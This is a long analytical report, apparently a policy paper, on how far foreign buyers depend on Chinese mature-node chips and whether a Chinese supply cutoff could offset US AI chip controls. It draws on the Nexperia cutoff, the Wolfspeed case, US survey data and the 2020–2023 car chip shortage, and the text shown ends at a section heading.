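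Europe may not have that spare capacity. Rühlig cites an estimate that European industry will need to import the equivalent of at least 8.2 million wafers a year by 2030. In addition, about 87% of Europe's planned mature-node capacity belongs to companies that make their own designs, which are less able than foundries to make chips for other customers. Rühlig agrees with Ebrahimi and Triolo that China does not have general overcapacity in these chips. He still expects Europe to become more dependent on China, because China is building to meet real demand and no one else is building as much.

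### What the Nexperia cutoff changes

Ebrahimi and Triolo wrote before October 2025, when Beijing barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting certain finished parts without a licence. Neither appears to have revisited his argument since. Hazarika (2025), writing for S&P Global Mobility during the cutoff, estimated that Nexperia had about 5% of the world market for silicon discretes in cars by revenue, though a much higher share by number of parts. Nexperia mostly sold standard products, and Infineon, Onsemi, STMicroelectronics and others had equivalents. But he warned that a car often contains hundreds of Nexperia parts and that approving replacements would take time.

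The Jerusalem Post reports that the shortage forced Nissan and Honda to cut production. According to *Europe's chip crisis* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, car companies had found solutions by March 2026. The sceptics were therefore right that buyers would find ways round a cutoff, but buyers still suffered losses in the meantime, even though other companies made such chips. Market share by value was also a poor guide to the harm. Yole Group, which takes products apart to estimate their costs, found that Nexperia's parts make up only about 1% of the value of a car's chips.

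The cutoff also exposed a gap in how Ebrahimi and Triolo measured China's position, because both concentrated on wafer fabrication. Ebrahimi mentions that China leads the world in packaging, with a 38% share, but gives it little weight because it is the industry's lowest-value step. Nexperia was vulnerable in packaging. Hazarika, citing the chair of Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, reports that about 80% of the company's capacity for finished products was in mainland China. A long contract offers no protection against such a cutoff, because it binds the supplier but not the government that controls exports.

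The Nexperia cutoff does not affect Ebrahimi's argument about domestic demand. It did not involve SMIC or Hua Hong, and a halt in one company's exports is not evidence about whether China will flood the market. Nexperia was an established European chipmaker when Wingtech bought it, so Beijing's hold over its products owed little to China's new foundries.

Two think tanks also stress ownership. Bruegel (2025) treats the case as a warning about Chinese investment in Europe, and CEPA describes the dispute as fundamentally about who controls companies and factories. This explanation limits what can be concluded from the cutoff, but CEPA still concludes that China can shut off the flow of components.

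### Conditions for the sceptical view

By the simple test of leverage, sceptics need only show that buyers would lose less from a cutoff than Washington thinks its AI chip controls are worth. They could still be right if a cutoff idled car factories, as long as buyers could replace the missing parts soon enough to keep their losses below that level.

For that to happen, Chinese companies must remain minor suppliers of the parts that are hardest to replace. In 2024 Ebrahimi put Chinese-designed chips at only 4.5% of the world's car chips. That share would grow if foreign carmakers began to buy these chips, as in the first of Triolo's two outcomes.

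Makers outside China must also have spare capacity to fabricate and package the missing parts. Ebrahimi's forecast that foreign chips will be pushed out of the Chinese market complicates his own side's argument. Those chips would at first add to the supply available elsewhere, but their makers may close production lines if they cannot find new customers.

Buyers need stocks or an already approved second supplier to keep working while they switch. Hazarika expected distributors' stocks to cover some of that time and Bosch, among other parts makers, to help limit the damage, but Bosch was one of the companies that had to cut working hours.

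## The view that the main danger is the loss of other producers

On the third view, China could gain leverage without withholding any chips. Low Chinese prices would gradually lead producers elsewhere to stop investing, and a threat to cut off supply would carry much weight only once buyers had few alternatives. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised this concern in its December 2024 survey report, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) raised it with the US Trade Representative two months later.

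China's present market share matters less on this view than whether companies outside China are still building factories.

### How low prices could remove suppliers

The process begins with public money. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) estimates that China has given its chip industry more than $100 billion in direct state support. The main national fund started with $19.3 billion in 2014 and added $28.4 billion in 2019 and $47.7 billion in 2024. About 55% of the first round went into chip manufacturing, and 89% of that share went into mature nodes.

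Much of the support comes as share purchases on terms no private investor would offer. A company whose owners don't demand a normal return can build factories that would otherwise be unprofitable. Once a factory exists, its owner has reason to keep it running as long as chip prices cover materials, power and wages, because the money for the building and machines has already been spent.

Competitors then have to match the lower price or lose orders. For example, a hypothetical chipmaker outside China has annual sales of $100 million and costs of $85 million, a margin of 15%. A Chinese competitor offers equivalent chips for 10% less. If the chipmaker matches that price and sells as many chips as before, its revenue falls to $90 million while its costs stay the same. Its profit falls by two thirds, from $15 million to $5 million.

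The chipmaker could hold its price instead. If $60 million of its costs are fixed and $25 million vary with output, losing 13% of its orders would reduce its profit about as much as matching the price would. Losing 20% would eliminate its profit.

The existing factory still covers its costs after the price cut, so it stays open, but a new one is harder to justify. If a similar factory cost $150 million to build, its annual return would fall from 10% to about 3%, probably less than the interest on that money. Companies therefore cancel new projects before they close factories, and buyers may notice nothing for years while the old lines keep supplying them.

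In the simple test of leverage, the loss of other producers lengthens *T*, the time buyers need to switch. Switching may take months if another company has an idle production line, but it takes years if buyers have to wait for a new factory. China would also have less reason to fear losing customers permanently during a cutoff.

### What American chip suppliers reported

The Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed companies that use chips, and also 22 organisations that supply them in the United States. Where these suppliers could compare prices, PRC-based foundries were cheaper for 72% of wafers, and their median price was 10% lower. The suppliers cited cost as a reason for choosing a foundry for 54% of the products they listed.

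The suppliers had no alternative to a PRC-based foundry for 31% of the chips. Another 41% were already made at other foundries as well. Some suppliers had looked for a foundry outside China but found none willing to take the work, partly because it paid too little.

The Bureau of Industry and Security sees this as a sign of the wider danger that Chinese expansion will discourage investment elsewhere. The Bureau may be right, but low-margin chips would attract little investment even without Chinese competition, and the survey data are not enough to separate the two causes.

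The business at stake was also small. Three-quarters of the chips that American companies sold came from firms that did not use PRC-based foundries, and the remaining firms used them for 6% of their production. Chips from these foundries made up less than 2% of the surveyed companies' sales. If the chips with no alternative foundry sold for typical prices, they made up well under 1% of sales. Several suppliers used Chinese foundries mainly to serve customers in China.

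The suppliers' plans suggest that dependence will grow slowly. 77% of suppliers expected to use foundries more by 2032, but only 32% expected to use PRC-based ones more. One supplier planned to expand in China because "no other region is growing mature node capacity like China". Another expected to have to cut its own prices to keep its market share.

### The industry association's warning

SIA warned in its submission to a Section 301 investigation that if Chinese investment kept outpacing world demand, it could crowd out investment in other regions or force competitors out of the market. Section 301 is the part of US trade law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices.

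The submission shows China's share of mature-node capacity rising from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023, while Japan's share fell from 19% to 15% and that of the United States from 14% to 12%. But capacity outside China still grew, from about 4.8 million to 5.5 million wafers a month by SIA's own totals, though more slowly than demand.

SIA also reports that American chip designers without their own factories worry that demand for foundry capacity outside China will keep exceeding supply. Such a shortage can exist alongside the glut SIA fears, because much of the capacity outside China belongs to companies that make only their own chips. In the United States, foundries own about 14% of mature-node capacity.

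Despite these concerns, the Semiconductor Industry Association urged caution. It wrote that there was "no simple solution" and asked the government to consult its members at every stage, consider indirect effects on supply chains and act together with allies. Its members would be among the first to gain from protection, so this caution deserves some weight. But they also have business in China to lose. The country bought 29% of the world's chips in 2023, and Beijing has punished foreign companies through investigations and blacklists.

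### Silicon carbide and Wolfspeed

Silicon carbide is the clearest case of the feared process, and the price gap there was far wider than 10%. Chipmakers use wafers of the material to build power chips for electric cars and, increasingly, AI data centres. Wolfspeed, an American company that makes both wafers and chips, had 33.7% of the wafer market in 2024, according to TrendForce figures in Techzine's *Chipmaker Wolfspeed faces bankruptcy due to Chinese price pressure*. Two Chinese companies, TanKeBlue and SICC, had reached about 17% each. Chinese suppliers were soon charging as little as a third of Wolfspeed's old price.

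Wolfspeed announced in November 2024 that it would cut a fifth of its workforce, and it filed for bankruptcy protection in June 2025. Chinese competition was only one cause. Compound Semiconductor's *Wolfspeed Rejuvenated by restructuring* also cites heavy borrowing to expand in a softening market, and TechInsights (2025) points to the company's high costs and the slow adoption of electric cars. Wolfspeed expected the bankruptcy to cut its debt by about 70%, or $4.6 billion. A company with less debt might have avoided bankruptcy at the same prices.

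Wolfspeed went on delivering wafers and chips throughout its bankruptcy, so the market did not lose a supplier. Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts.

Later events fit the third view better. Wolfspeed's quarterly revenue from materials, mainly wafers, fell from $78.4 million in mid-2025 to $43.3 million a year later, according to Semiconductor Today's *Wolfspeed’s device revenue rebound driven by AI data center business*. The company attributed the fall largely to weaker demand and stronger competition. Materials revenue fell further the next quarter, to $38.2 million, as Semiconductor Today's *Wolfspeed’s revenue rebounds by 3.6% in September quarter to $155m* reports. Wolfspeed's adjusted gross margin was −12.8%, meaning its products cost more to make than they sold for, mainly because its factories were underused. Its spending on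 plant and equipment fell from $103.9 million a year earlier to $11 million, which went to maintenance.

*China's SiC race shifts from EVs to AI data centers* (Li, 2026) reports that SICC had overtaken Wolfspeed by June 2026. The Japanese chipmaker Renesas had already decided to give up on silicon carbide power chips for electric cars, according to a Nikkei report cited in *The fallout of Wolfspeed's potential bankruptcy* (Electronics360, 2025).

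Wolfspeed still has customers and a government that want it to survive. Its revenue from AI data centres more than doubled in a year. In October 2026 the US Department of War announced a conditional loan commitment of $1.5 billion, though Wolfspeed's chief executive said the money was not for building more sites. Gasgoo's *Infineon Locks in Long-term Wolfspeed SiC Wafer Orders* (2026) reports that the German chipmaker Infineon signed a multi-year agreement to buy Wolfspeed's newer, larger wafers.

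Silicon carbide shows that Chinese competition can help halt a leading rival's expansion within about two years, but it is an imperfect guide to the rest of the market. Three companies selling fairly similar products had about two-thirds of the silicon carbide wafer market in 2024. Mature-node chips are far more varied, and the typical Chinese discount on a foundry wafer was 10%, compared with two-thirds for silicon carbide.

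### Prices and factory use in 2026

*AI demand lifts UMC, VIS, PSMC revenue* (Chen, 2026) reports that foundries competed hard on price at mature nodes from 2023 to 2025. The price war began to fade in late 2025. In I-Connect007's *2H25 Foundry Utilization Exceeds Expectations, Some Players Are Prepared for Price Hikes*, TrendForce forecast that some foundries, particularly Chinese ones, would be running at almost full capacity by the end of the year. The article also reported that Chinese foundries were planning to raise prices.

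Demand from AI then tightened the market. Each accelerator needs dozens of power regulators and other supporting chips, most of them made on older 8-inch wafer lines. The ten largest foundries used about 80% of their 8-inch capacity in 2025 and 88% in 2026, according to TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026). Their prices rose by an average of 5% to 15% in the first half of 2026.

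UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that specialises in mature nodes, reached 92% utilisation in the third quarter, according to *Fab Utilization, Explained* (Sean, 2026). Chen (2026) reports in *Vanguard International Semiconductor sees AI demand lift mature-node prices through 2027* that UMC's competitor Vanguard expects mature-node supply to stay short through 2027.

The increases have reached chip buyers too. Chipmakers including Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics raised prices during the year, generally by 10% to 20%, according to the Chinese industry article *晶圆代工业，集体涨涨涨* (丰宁, 2026).

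These figures weaken the claim that China has created a general glut. Chinese 8-inch factories were the first to fill up, so their owners had little reason to sell cheaply. The smaller foundries have regained margins of about 30% (Chen and Chen, 2026, *Second-tier foundries' repair rally lifts margins back to 30%*), which gives them money to invest. But demand for consumer electronics remains weak, and TrendForce reports that many customers are trying to postpone further price increases.

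Some producers outside China are nevertheless leaving parts of the market. TSMC and Samsung began cutting 8-inch capacity in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce's *Rising AI-Driven Demand for Power ICs and Capacity Cuts* (2026) forecast that global 8-inch capacity would shrink by 2.4% in 2026. TSMC also plans to reduce its 12-inch mature-node capacity over one to three years. The large foundries are moving towards advanced chips and packaging. Years of low prices may have made that choice easier, but the third view does not predict that they would keep cutting while prices rise.

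Chinese foundries gain from these cuts. Some customers have moved display-driver and image-sensor chips to them for stable prices and available capacity, according to TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026). Chinese companies also account for nearly 70% of the expansion in 12-inch mature-node capacity. Production could therefore become more concentrated in China even if Chinese prices aren't unusually low.

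The tight market could also make a cutoff more harmful now. During a glut, buyers who lose a Chinese supplier can turn to idle production lines elsewhere. When foundries are 90% full, they can raise output by only about a ninth, even if every line can make the missing chips. The shortage may therefore give China more leverage in the short term, even though it weakens the argument that there is overcapacity.

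### Weak demand, cheap chips and the return of rivals

One reply to the third view is that weak demand hurt chipmakers everywhere between 2023 and 2025, including those in China. Other foundries' margins recovered when demand returned in 2026, even though Chinese capacity was still growing. This is rough evidence that weak demand explains much of the slump at ordinary foundries. Wolfspeed's materials revenue, however, kept falling even as data centres bought more of its finished chips, so Chinese competition probably did more lasting damage in silicon carbide wafers.

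Another reply is that low prices help companies that buy chips. One respondent to the Commerce Department's survey expected global investment in mature nodes, including China's, to lower its production costs and make its products more competitive. SIA valued the US market for mature-node chips at $72 billion in 2023. If all these chips became 10% cheaper, buyers would save $7.2 billion a year. This overstates the saving, because the 10% discount applies to foundry wafers, which are only part of a chip's cost.

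In the earlier hypothetical, a 120-day cutoff cost buyers $36 billion, or five years of these savings. Buyers might reasonably accept the risk if they expected such a cutoff less than once every five years.

That calculation treats buyers as a single group, but each company chooses its own supplier. A company that switches to a Chinese foundry keeps the whole discount, while all buyers share the harm if another producer leaves the market. One chip supplier told the Bureau of Industry and Security that some of its customers cared about resilience, while others appeared to decide mainly on price. The supplier was unsure how far customers would commit to buying the local capacity they said they needed.

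Critics can also argue that a Chinese monopoly would not last. If Chinese companies drove out their rivals and then raised prices, the higher prices would attract new competitors. Investment outside China has continued. SIA counted 90 new semiconductor projects in the United States by August 2024, many of them for mature-node chips.

Events in 2026 suggest that competitors would return slowly. Prices for 8-inch production have risen, yet TrendForce expects world capacity to keep shrinking until at least mid-2027. Even where another foundry has spare capacity, a new chip design typically takes almost a year to reach mass production.

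## How far buyers depend on Chinese mature-node production

All three views depend on how much of the world's mature-node supply China makes and how much of that output foreign buyers use. China's share of production has roughly doubled since 2015. Chips from Chinese-owned foundries are still a small part of what goes into American products, but most of those products contain at least one, and many manufacturers do not know which.

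### China's share of world production

Rhodium Group estimates that China's share of mature-node production rose from 17% in 2015 to about 31% at the end of 2023. SIA has slightly higher figures, based on data from SEMI, the trade association for companies that supply chip factories. The share grew fastest at the newer mature nodes. Between 28 and 65 nanometres, it rose from 18% in 2020 to 31.5% in 2023, according to market data cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Service also cites TrendForce's estimate that China accounted for 34% of all mature-node output in 2024.

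The most recent figure covers only nodes between 22 and 40 nanometres. Lily Feng, the president of SEMI China, put China's share of that capacity at 37% for 2026 and expected it to reach 42% by 2028, according to The Financial Express' *AI boom accelerates China's chip industry growth as demand strains supply chain* (2026), a Reuters story. The plans in Rühlig's data would have put China's share of capacity in a similar range of nodes at only about 31% in 2028. The two counts may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that Chinese companies built more than they had announced or that companies elsewhere built less.

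The number of chips has grown faster than the share. China's larger industrial companies made 484 billion integrated circuits in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015, which is growth of about 16% a year (Wang, 2026, *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*). The count includes memory and advanced chips but excludes diodes and single transistors, which are not integrated circuits.

Projections for the rest of the decade vary widely. The lowest is Yole Group's, reported in CRN Asia's *China could overtake Taiwan as world's biggest chip manufacturer by 2030*. The highest is the US Trade Representative's, cited in a briefing by the law firm Thompson Hine, *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation on China's Targeting of the Semiconductor Industry* (2024). TrendForce has made two different forecasts for 2027. The older one appears in TechPowerUp's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity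 Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023), and Rhodium Group cites the newer one.

| Year | China's projected share | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 33% | Mature-node capacity (2023 forecast) | TechPowerUp |
| 2027 | 39% | Mature-node capacity (cited in 2024) | Rhodium Group |
| 2028 | 42% | Capacity at 22–40 nm | The Financial Express |
| 2029 | About 50% | Capacity for mature logic chips | Thompson Hine |
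| 2030 | Over 38% | Mature-node capacity | Congressional Research Service |
| 2030 | 30% | Foundry capacity at all nodes | CRN Asia |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference between the forecasts comes from which chips they count. Yole Group's forecast covers foundries at every node, so it includes TSMC's advanced factories, which lower China's share. The US Trade Representative's forecast covers only logic chips, which process digital signals, so it leaves out the power chips and discretes that many Japanese and European companies make.

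The older TrendForce forecast gives Taiwan 49% of mature-node capacity in 2023, well above its share in either of Rühlig's node ranges. TrendForce probably counted only foundries, leaving out companies such as Infineon and Texas Instruments that make the chips they design.

Some sources also treat capacity and output as the same thing. Capacity is the number of wafers that factories could process, and output is what they actually make. If China has 33% of world capacity and its factories run at 90% of capacity while factories elsewhere run at 75%, China makes 37% of the chips. China's share of output may have risen above its share of capacity in this way in 2026. Hsiao (2026) reports in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that Chinese foundries ran full in the first half of the year, largely on orders from Chinese customers. Foundries elsewhere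 were busy too, so the effect is probably small.

Estimates of Chinese chip production depend on whether they include foreign-owned plants in China. Rhodium Group cites a TechInsights estimate that Chinese companies met about 12% of China's demand for chips of all kinds in 2023. Adding the plants that TSMC, Samsung and other foreign companies run in China raises the figure to 23%. Although ownership matters for judging the strength of Chinese industry, a plant's location matters more for leverage because Beijing can bar exports from any plant on its territory.

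An OECD study recommends separating chip factories by node, process technology and business model. None of the national shares above is broken down by all three.

The forecasts have a mixed record. *Dominance by Design* (Stewart, 2025), testimony to a US congressional commission, presented industry data projecting that the supply of chips at 22 and 28 nanometres would exceed demand by 230% in 2027. But by mid-2026 Chinese foundries were full and raising prices. Judging by the various figures, China probably makes somewhat more than a third of the world's mature-node chips now and will make about two-fifths by 2030.

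### Why China built so much

In 2014 the Chinese government issued plans for a chip industry that would lead in every stage of production by 2030 and meet 80% of domestic demand. The Congressional Research Service puts the state funding announced for these aims at more than $150 billion. Stewart, who heads the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, counts about $45 billion from provincial funds in addition to the national fund. Chipmakers also receive cheap land and tax breaks, and state bodies are major owners of SMIC and Hua Hong.

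Some of the official targets concern foreign markets. USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) counts more than 100 central and local plans for the industry over 25 years. The last market-share target Beijing published was 56% of international sales and 80% of domestic sales. That target is better evidence that China intends to dominate world markets than the price cuts the Jamestown Foundation cites, but it doesn't show that China plans to withhold supply. Targets are a poor guide to results. Two years before the deadline for the 70% goal in Made in China 2025, Chinese-owned plants met 12% of the country's demand, or 23% if foreign-owned plants in China are included.

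Chinese demand grew at the same time. Beijing supported electric cars and clean energy, which both use large numbers of mature-node chips. Linghao Bao of the consultancy Trivium China describes the growth in chip production as a by-product of that support (Lim 2024, *China is poised to dominate the market for legacy chips*). Chinese chips had also become good enough for many uses by then, so manufacturers had less reason to import.

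US export controls also encouraged the growth of China's mature-node production. They shifted investment from advanced factories to mature ones, frightened Chinese manufacturers into looking for domestic suppliers, and led chipmakers to buy machines while they still could. China imported $49.2 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, more than twice as much as Taiwan, the next largest importer.

The timing suggests that the controls were not the main cause of the growth up to 2023. SIA gives China's share of mature-node capacity every two years:

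| Year | China's share | Increase over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 19% | |
| 2017 | 21% | 2 points |
| 2019 | 24% | 3 points |
| 2021 | 28% | 4 points |
| 2023 | 33% | 5 points |

Nine of the 14 points came before the broad controls of October 2022. The last increase is the largest, but it continues an earlier trend. Factories take years to build, so companies must have begun building much of the 2023 capacity before the controls existed. But Washington had already restricted Huawei and some other Chinese companies, and those measures may account for part of the growth before 2022.

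Two forecasts by SEMI cover 300-millimetre wafers, the larger size that most newer factories use. In the earlier one, SEMI expected China's share to rise from 19% in 2021 to 23% in 2025, and named government investment among the reasons. In March 2023, it expected a rise from 22% in 2022 to 25% in 2026, and said that US export controls would lead China to keep directing its investment to mature technology. Although SEMI had added the controls to its explanation, it expected a smaller four-year gain, of three percentage points instead of four.

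These forecasts include advanced chips as well as mature ones. They fit the idea that the controls changed what China built more than how much it built. State money and domestic demand explain most of the expansion up to 2023. The controls probably explain more of the expansion since then, because companies have had time to change their plans. To the extent that they do, tightening the controls adds to the capacity Beijing could threaten to withhold.

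### What American manufacturers know about their chips

Much of China's output goes to Chinese customers, so a particular buyer may not get a third of its chips from China even though China has a third of world capacity. The best evidence on American buyers is the survey that the Commerce Department began in January 2024 under the Defense Production Act. It covered 22 chip suppliers and 97 end users, meaning companies that put chips, or components containing chips, into their products.

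These companies made cars, aircraft, weapons, medical devices, industrial equipment, consumer goods and computer hardware. Together they had nearly $3 trillion in annual revenue, and their products contained an estimated $111 billion of chips, more than a sixth of world chip sales in 2023.

The Bureau of Industry and Security asked companies whether their products contained chips from PRC-based foundries. Of the 97 companies, 44% could not tell, 38% said that some did, and 17% said that none did. The bureau's press release, *BIS Publishes Assessment on the Use of Mature-Node Chips* (2024), rounds the 44% up to "about half" and quotes the bureau's head, Alan Estevez, calling companies "shockingly unaware" of their sources.

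Buyers often don't know who made their chips, partly because several companies stand between them and the factory. A carmaker buys a control unit from a parts maker, which buys chips from a distributor, which buys them from a chip designer, which may hire a foundry. Some suppliers also treat the details as trade secrets. Taking the product apart often doesn't help, because a chip may carry no visible sign of who fabricated it or where. Even for defence products that contained or probably contained a Chinese-made chip, companies could name the foundry in only 23% of cases.

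The bureau also asked whether individual products contained chips from PRC-based foundries. Products that contained or probably contained at least one such chip accounted for 66% of the companies' sales. Another 11% of sales came from products for which respondents could not even make an estimate. Only 10% came from products that respondents could say with high confidence contained no such chip.

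Yet these chips made up only 2.8% of the chips in the products by number, and 1.3% by value. If the share by value applies to the full $111 billion, they were worth about $1.4 billion. Their average price was less than half that of all chips in the survey, because PRC-based foundries specialise in cheaper kinds. Nearly all of them came from American or European designers, so a manufacturer could depend on a Chinese foundry without having any Chinese suppliers.

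Respondents' ignorance does not seem to explain the low shares. Companies fully confident in their knowledge put the share by value at 1.6%, fairly confident ones at 0.7%, and less confident ones at 1.1%. Respondents had no knowledge of the chips in a tenth of their products by value, but even if Chinese-made chips were ten times as common in that tenth as in the rest, the overall share would be only about 2.5%.

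### How a few chips reach most products

A small share of chips can reach most products because each product contains so many. Suppose that every chip has a 2.8% chance of coming from a PRC-based foundry, whatever the origin of the chips around it. The probability that a product with *n* chips contains none from such a foundry is then

(1 − 0.028)ⁿ

A product with 25 chips has about a 49% chance of containing none from PRC-based foundries, and one with 100 chips has about a 6% chance. The average car in the survey had more than 1,700 chips. At the same rate, about 48 of them would come from PRC-based foundries, and the chance of a car containing none would be practically zero.

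The calculation shows that the two results are compatible, but whether one chip in a product is Chinese-made is not independent of whether the others are. If it were, a product would need only 38 chips to have a 66% chance of containing a Chinese-made one. Many products in the survey had hundreds or thousands of chips, so nearly all of those should have contained at least one. But products with Chinese-made chips would account for only 77% of sales even if every product that respondents knew nothing about contained one. Chinese-made chips must therefore be concentrated in some products and rare in others.

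Three large companies account for much of this concentration. They used more than half of the mature-node chips that respondents identified, and 80% of those from PRC-based foundries. If they used exactly half of all the chips by number, about 4.5% of their chips would come from PRC-based foundries, compared with 1.1% for the other 94 companies. At those rates, a product with 100 chips would have a 1% chance of containing none from PRC-based foundries if one of the three made it, and a 32% chance if another company did. The average also depends heavily on the three companies' answers, so an error in one of them could change it considerably.

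Chinese-made chips also cluster within products, because a designer may use the same foundry for a whole family of parts and a car may contain dozens of copies of one part. Analog chips, which include power regulators, made up 58% of what the surveyed suppliers had PRC-based foundries make, but only 20% of revenue for all chip companies operating in the United States. A product that regulates a lot of power is therefore more likely to contain Chinese-made chips than one that mostly processes data.

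The work a cutoff would cause depends partly on how many different parts need replacing. A carmaker would have to find and test one replacement if the 48 chips in the average car were copies of a single voltage regulator, but 48 replacements if they were all different parts.

The 66% is closer to the share of sales that a sudden halt would put at risk, because one missing chip can hold up a finished product, while the 2.8% is closer to the amount of work that other foundries would have to take over. A cutoff could therefore do widespread damage at first and still require little new capacity to overcome. How long the damage lasted would depend mainly on how quickly buyers could approve replacement parts.

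Both figures include chips that other foundries already make. If the suppliers' figure of 31% for chips with no alternative foundry applied to the average car, about 15 of its 48 chips would have no other source.

### What the survey leaves out

The survey covered wafer fabrication by Chinese-owned companies, so it did not count chips that were only packaged at a Chinese plant, such as Nexperia's in Dongguan. Stewart puts China's share of the world's packaging and testing capacity at 30%, while Ebrahimi gives a figure of 38% for packaging.

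The United States imported more than 15 billion chips from China in 2024, 34% of its chip imports by number but only 5% by value. Only 1.6 billion of them were integrated circuits, and billions were diodes and transistors. The Chinese chips cost about 14 cents each on average, compared with well over a dollar for chips from other countries.

The 34% import share is about twelve times the survey's 2.8%, but the two figures measure different things. The import figure covers only chips imported separately, not inside other products, and it can include chips from foreign-owned plants in China and chips sent there only for packaging. Some of the gap probably consists of chips that the survey did not count as Chinese but whose export Beijing could stop.

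The bureau published one result that includes foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of TSMC, Samsung and Texas Instruments. With those factories included, products that probably contained a chip fabricated in China accounted for 84% of sales, compared with 66% without them. Products that respondents were highly confident contained no such chip accounted for less than 1% of sales. The bureau didn't recalculate the share of chips by number to include these factories, so 2.8% is a low estimate of what an order from Beijing could affect.

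The sample was also American. European and Japanese manufacturers may use more or fewer Chinese-made chips, and Rühlig's work suggests that Europe is more exposed. According to Rhodium Group, the European Commission began a similar survey of European industry.

The market has changed since 2024. According to TrendForce, so many display-driver and image-sensor orders had moved to Chinese foundries by May 2026 that Nexchip, which specialises in these chips, was short of capacity. These chips go into many kinds of screens and cameras, so 2.8% may now be too low for American products as well.

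Other changes could limit this dependence. A federal procurement ban that begins in December 2027 gives government contractors a reason to trace and replace Chinese-made chips. And if Chinese customers buy most of the added output, as Hsiao reports they did in early 2026, China's share of world capacity could keep rising without making American manufacturers more dependent on it.

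## How quickly missing chips can be replaced: the car chip shortage of 2020–2023

The car chip shortage of 2020–2023 is the largest recent test of how quickly buyers can replace missing chips. Over that period, carmakers built about 13 million fewer vehicles than planned, mainly because they lacked mature-node chips. Chip supply limited car production until mid-2023, about two and a half years after the first warnings.

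### How the shortage developed

In the spring of 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, car sales fell by as much as 80% in Europe, 70% in China and nearly 50% in the United States, according to McKinsey. Carmakers closed all their North American plants for eight weeks, as their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), told the Commerce Department. Parts makers ordered fewer chips, and chip companies cancelled orders with outside foundries, S&P Global reported.

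Foundries used the spare capacity to make chips for consumer electronics, which people were buying to work and study at home. Some electronics makers also stockpiled chips because geopolitical tensions threatened their access to chip factories. McKinsey estimates that this stockpiling raised demand for chips in wireless devices by 5% to 10%, an amount equal to a third of the car industry's chip purchases.

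Car sales recovered in the second half of 2020, sooner than the industry had expected. By then chip factories were running at close to 90% of capacity, which many in the industry regard as full. Carmakers and their suppliers had little claim on that capacity because they usually placed binding orders only a few weeks or months ahead, while buyers in other industries often committed for more than a year.

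A storm and a fire then reduced supply. In February 2021 a winter storm cut off power, gas and water in Texas, and the Dutch chipmaker NXP lost about a month of wafer production at its two factories in Austin (NXP 2021). In March a fire stopped production in part of the Naka factory of Renesas, a Japanese company that makes many of the world's car microcontrollers.

Covid-19 closures followed that summer in Malaysia, where Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics package and test chips. Unofficial guidelines required a factory to close for up to two weeks if more than three workers caught the virus, according to *This Southeast Asian country's COVID surge may worsen the car chip shortage* (Wu, Lee and Ngui, 2021). Ford suspended production of its F-150 pickup at one American plant, and Nissan stopped its lines in Tennessee for two weeks. Reuters (2021) reported that in September the data firm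 IHS Markit cut its forecast of world car production for the year by five million, citing the delays in packaging and testing. Packaging is more exposed to such closures than wafer fabrication because it needs more workers.

### The Naka fire

The fire at Naka is the part of the shortage that most resembles the sudden loss of one supplier. It damaged 11 machines, about 2% of the equipment in the building, but stopped production in the whole building. According to Renesas' *Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory (Naka Factory) Fire* (2021), about two-thirds of the building's products could in principle come from the company's other factories or from foundries. Renesas could not move them all immediately because demand for chips was already high.

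The company restarted production in the building on 17 April, four weeks after the fire, and reached full production on 24 June. It expected deliveries to return to normal around the third week of July, though Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) adds that some products might take longer. Customers therefore waited about four months for normal deliveries, even though Renesas repaired the building quickly and made some of the chips elsewhere.

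A third of the products had no alternative source, close to the 31% that American chip suppliers later reported for the chips they bought from PRC-based foundries. Losing a Chinese foundry might therefore leave a similar gap, but a government can halt exports for longer than a repair takes.

### Estimates of the cost

S&P Global Mobility estimates that the shortage prevented the production of more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, 3 million in 2022 and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023. The firm compared carmakers' announcements with its own estimates of what they had planned to build. The estimate depends on how realistic those plans were, and carmakers may not have announced every loss. AutoForecast Solutions, another research firm, reached a similar total of 13 million from the start of 2021, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Chipmakers to Automakers*.

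The $210 billion figure for the car industry comes from AlixPartners' *Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion* (2021). In September 2021, the consulting firm forecast that the industry would lose that much revenue and 7.7 million vehicles that year. Four months earlier, it had forecast losses of $110 billion and 3.9 million vehicles. The announcement does not explain the method, but both pairs of forecasts imply about $27,000 to $28,000 per vehicle. Later writers, including Ebrahimi and the US Commerce Department, often treat these forecasts as measured losses.

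Lost revenue also overstates the harm to carmakers, because they save on materials when they don't build a car. With fewer cars to sell, they used their chips in the most profitable models, raised prices and cut discounts, which shifted much of the cost to car buyers. S&P Global Mobility notes that some carmakers earned higher profits during the shortage.

The highest estimate of lost US output from the shortage is $240 billion in 2021. *Analysis for CHIPS Act and BIA Briefing*, which the U.S. Department of Commerce published to persuade Congress to subsidise chip factories, gives this figure without explaining how it was calculated. The same document credits AlixPartners with a projection that the shortage took one percentage point off growth. Shepardson (2022) reports that Brian Deese, then a White House adviser, gave reporters a similar figure. One percent of US output was about $230 billion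 at the time, so these are probably versions of a single estimate.

Car production can account for only part of that sum. In a survey by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), whose members make nearly all the cars sold in the United States, American plants were projected to lose production of about 1.3 million vehicles that year. Even at $50,000 each, those vehicles would have brought in $65 billion. The rest would have to come from other industries and from knock-on effects, and the department does not say how much it attributes to either.

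The difference matters for the simple test of leverage. If Washington valued a control on AI chips at $50 billion, as in the earlier hypothetical, a shortage that cost the United States $240 billion a year would outweigh the control after 76 days. A shortage that cost $65 billion a year would take 281 days.

### A 50-cent chip and a $50,000 car

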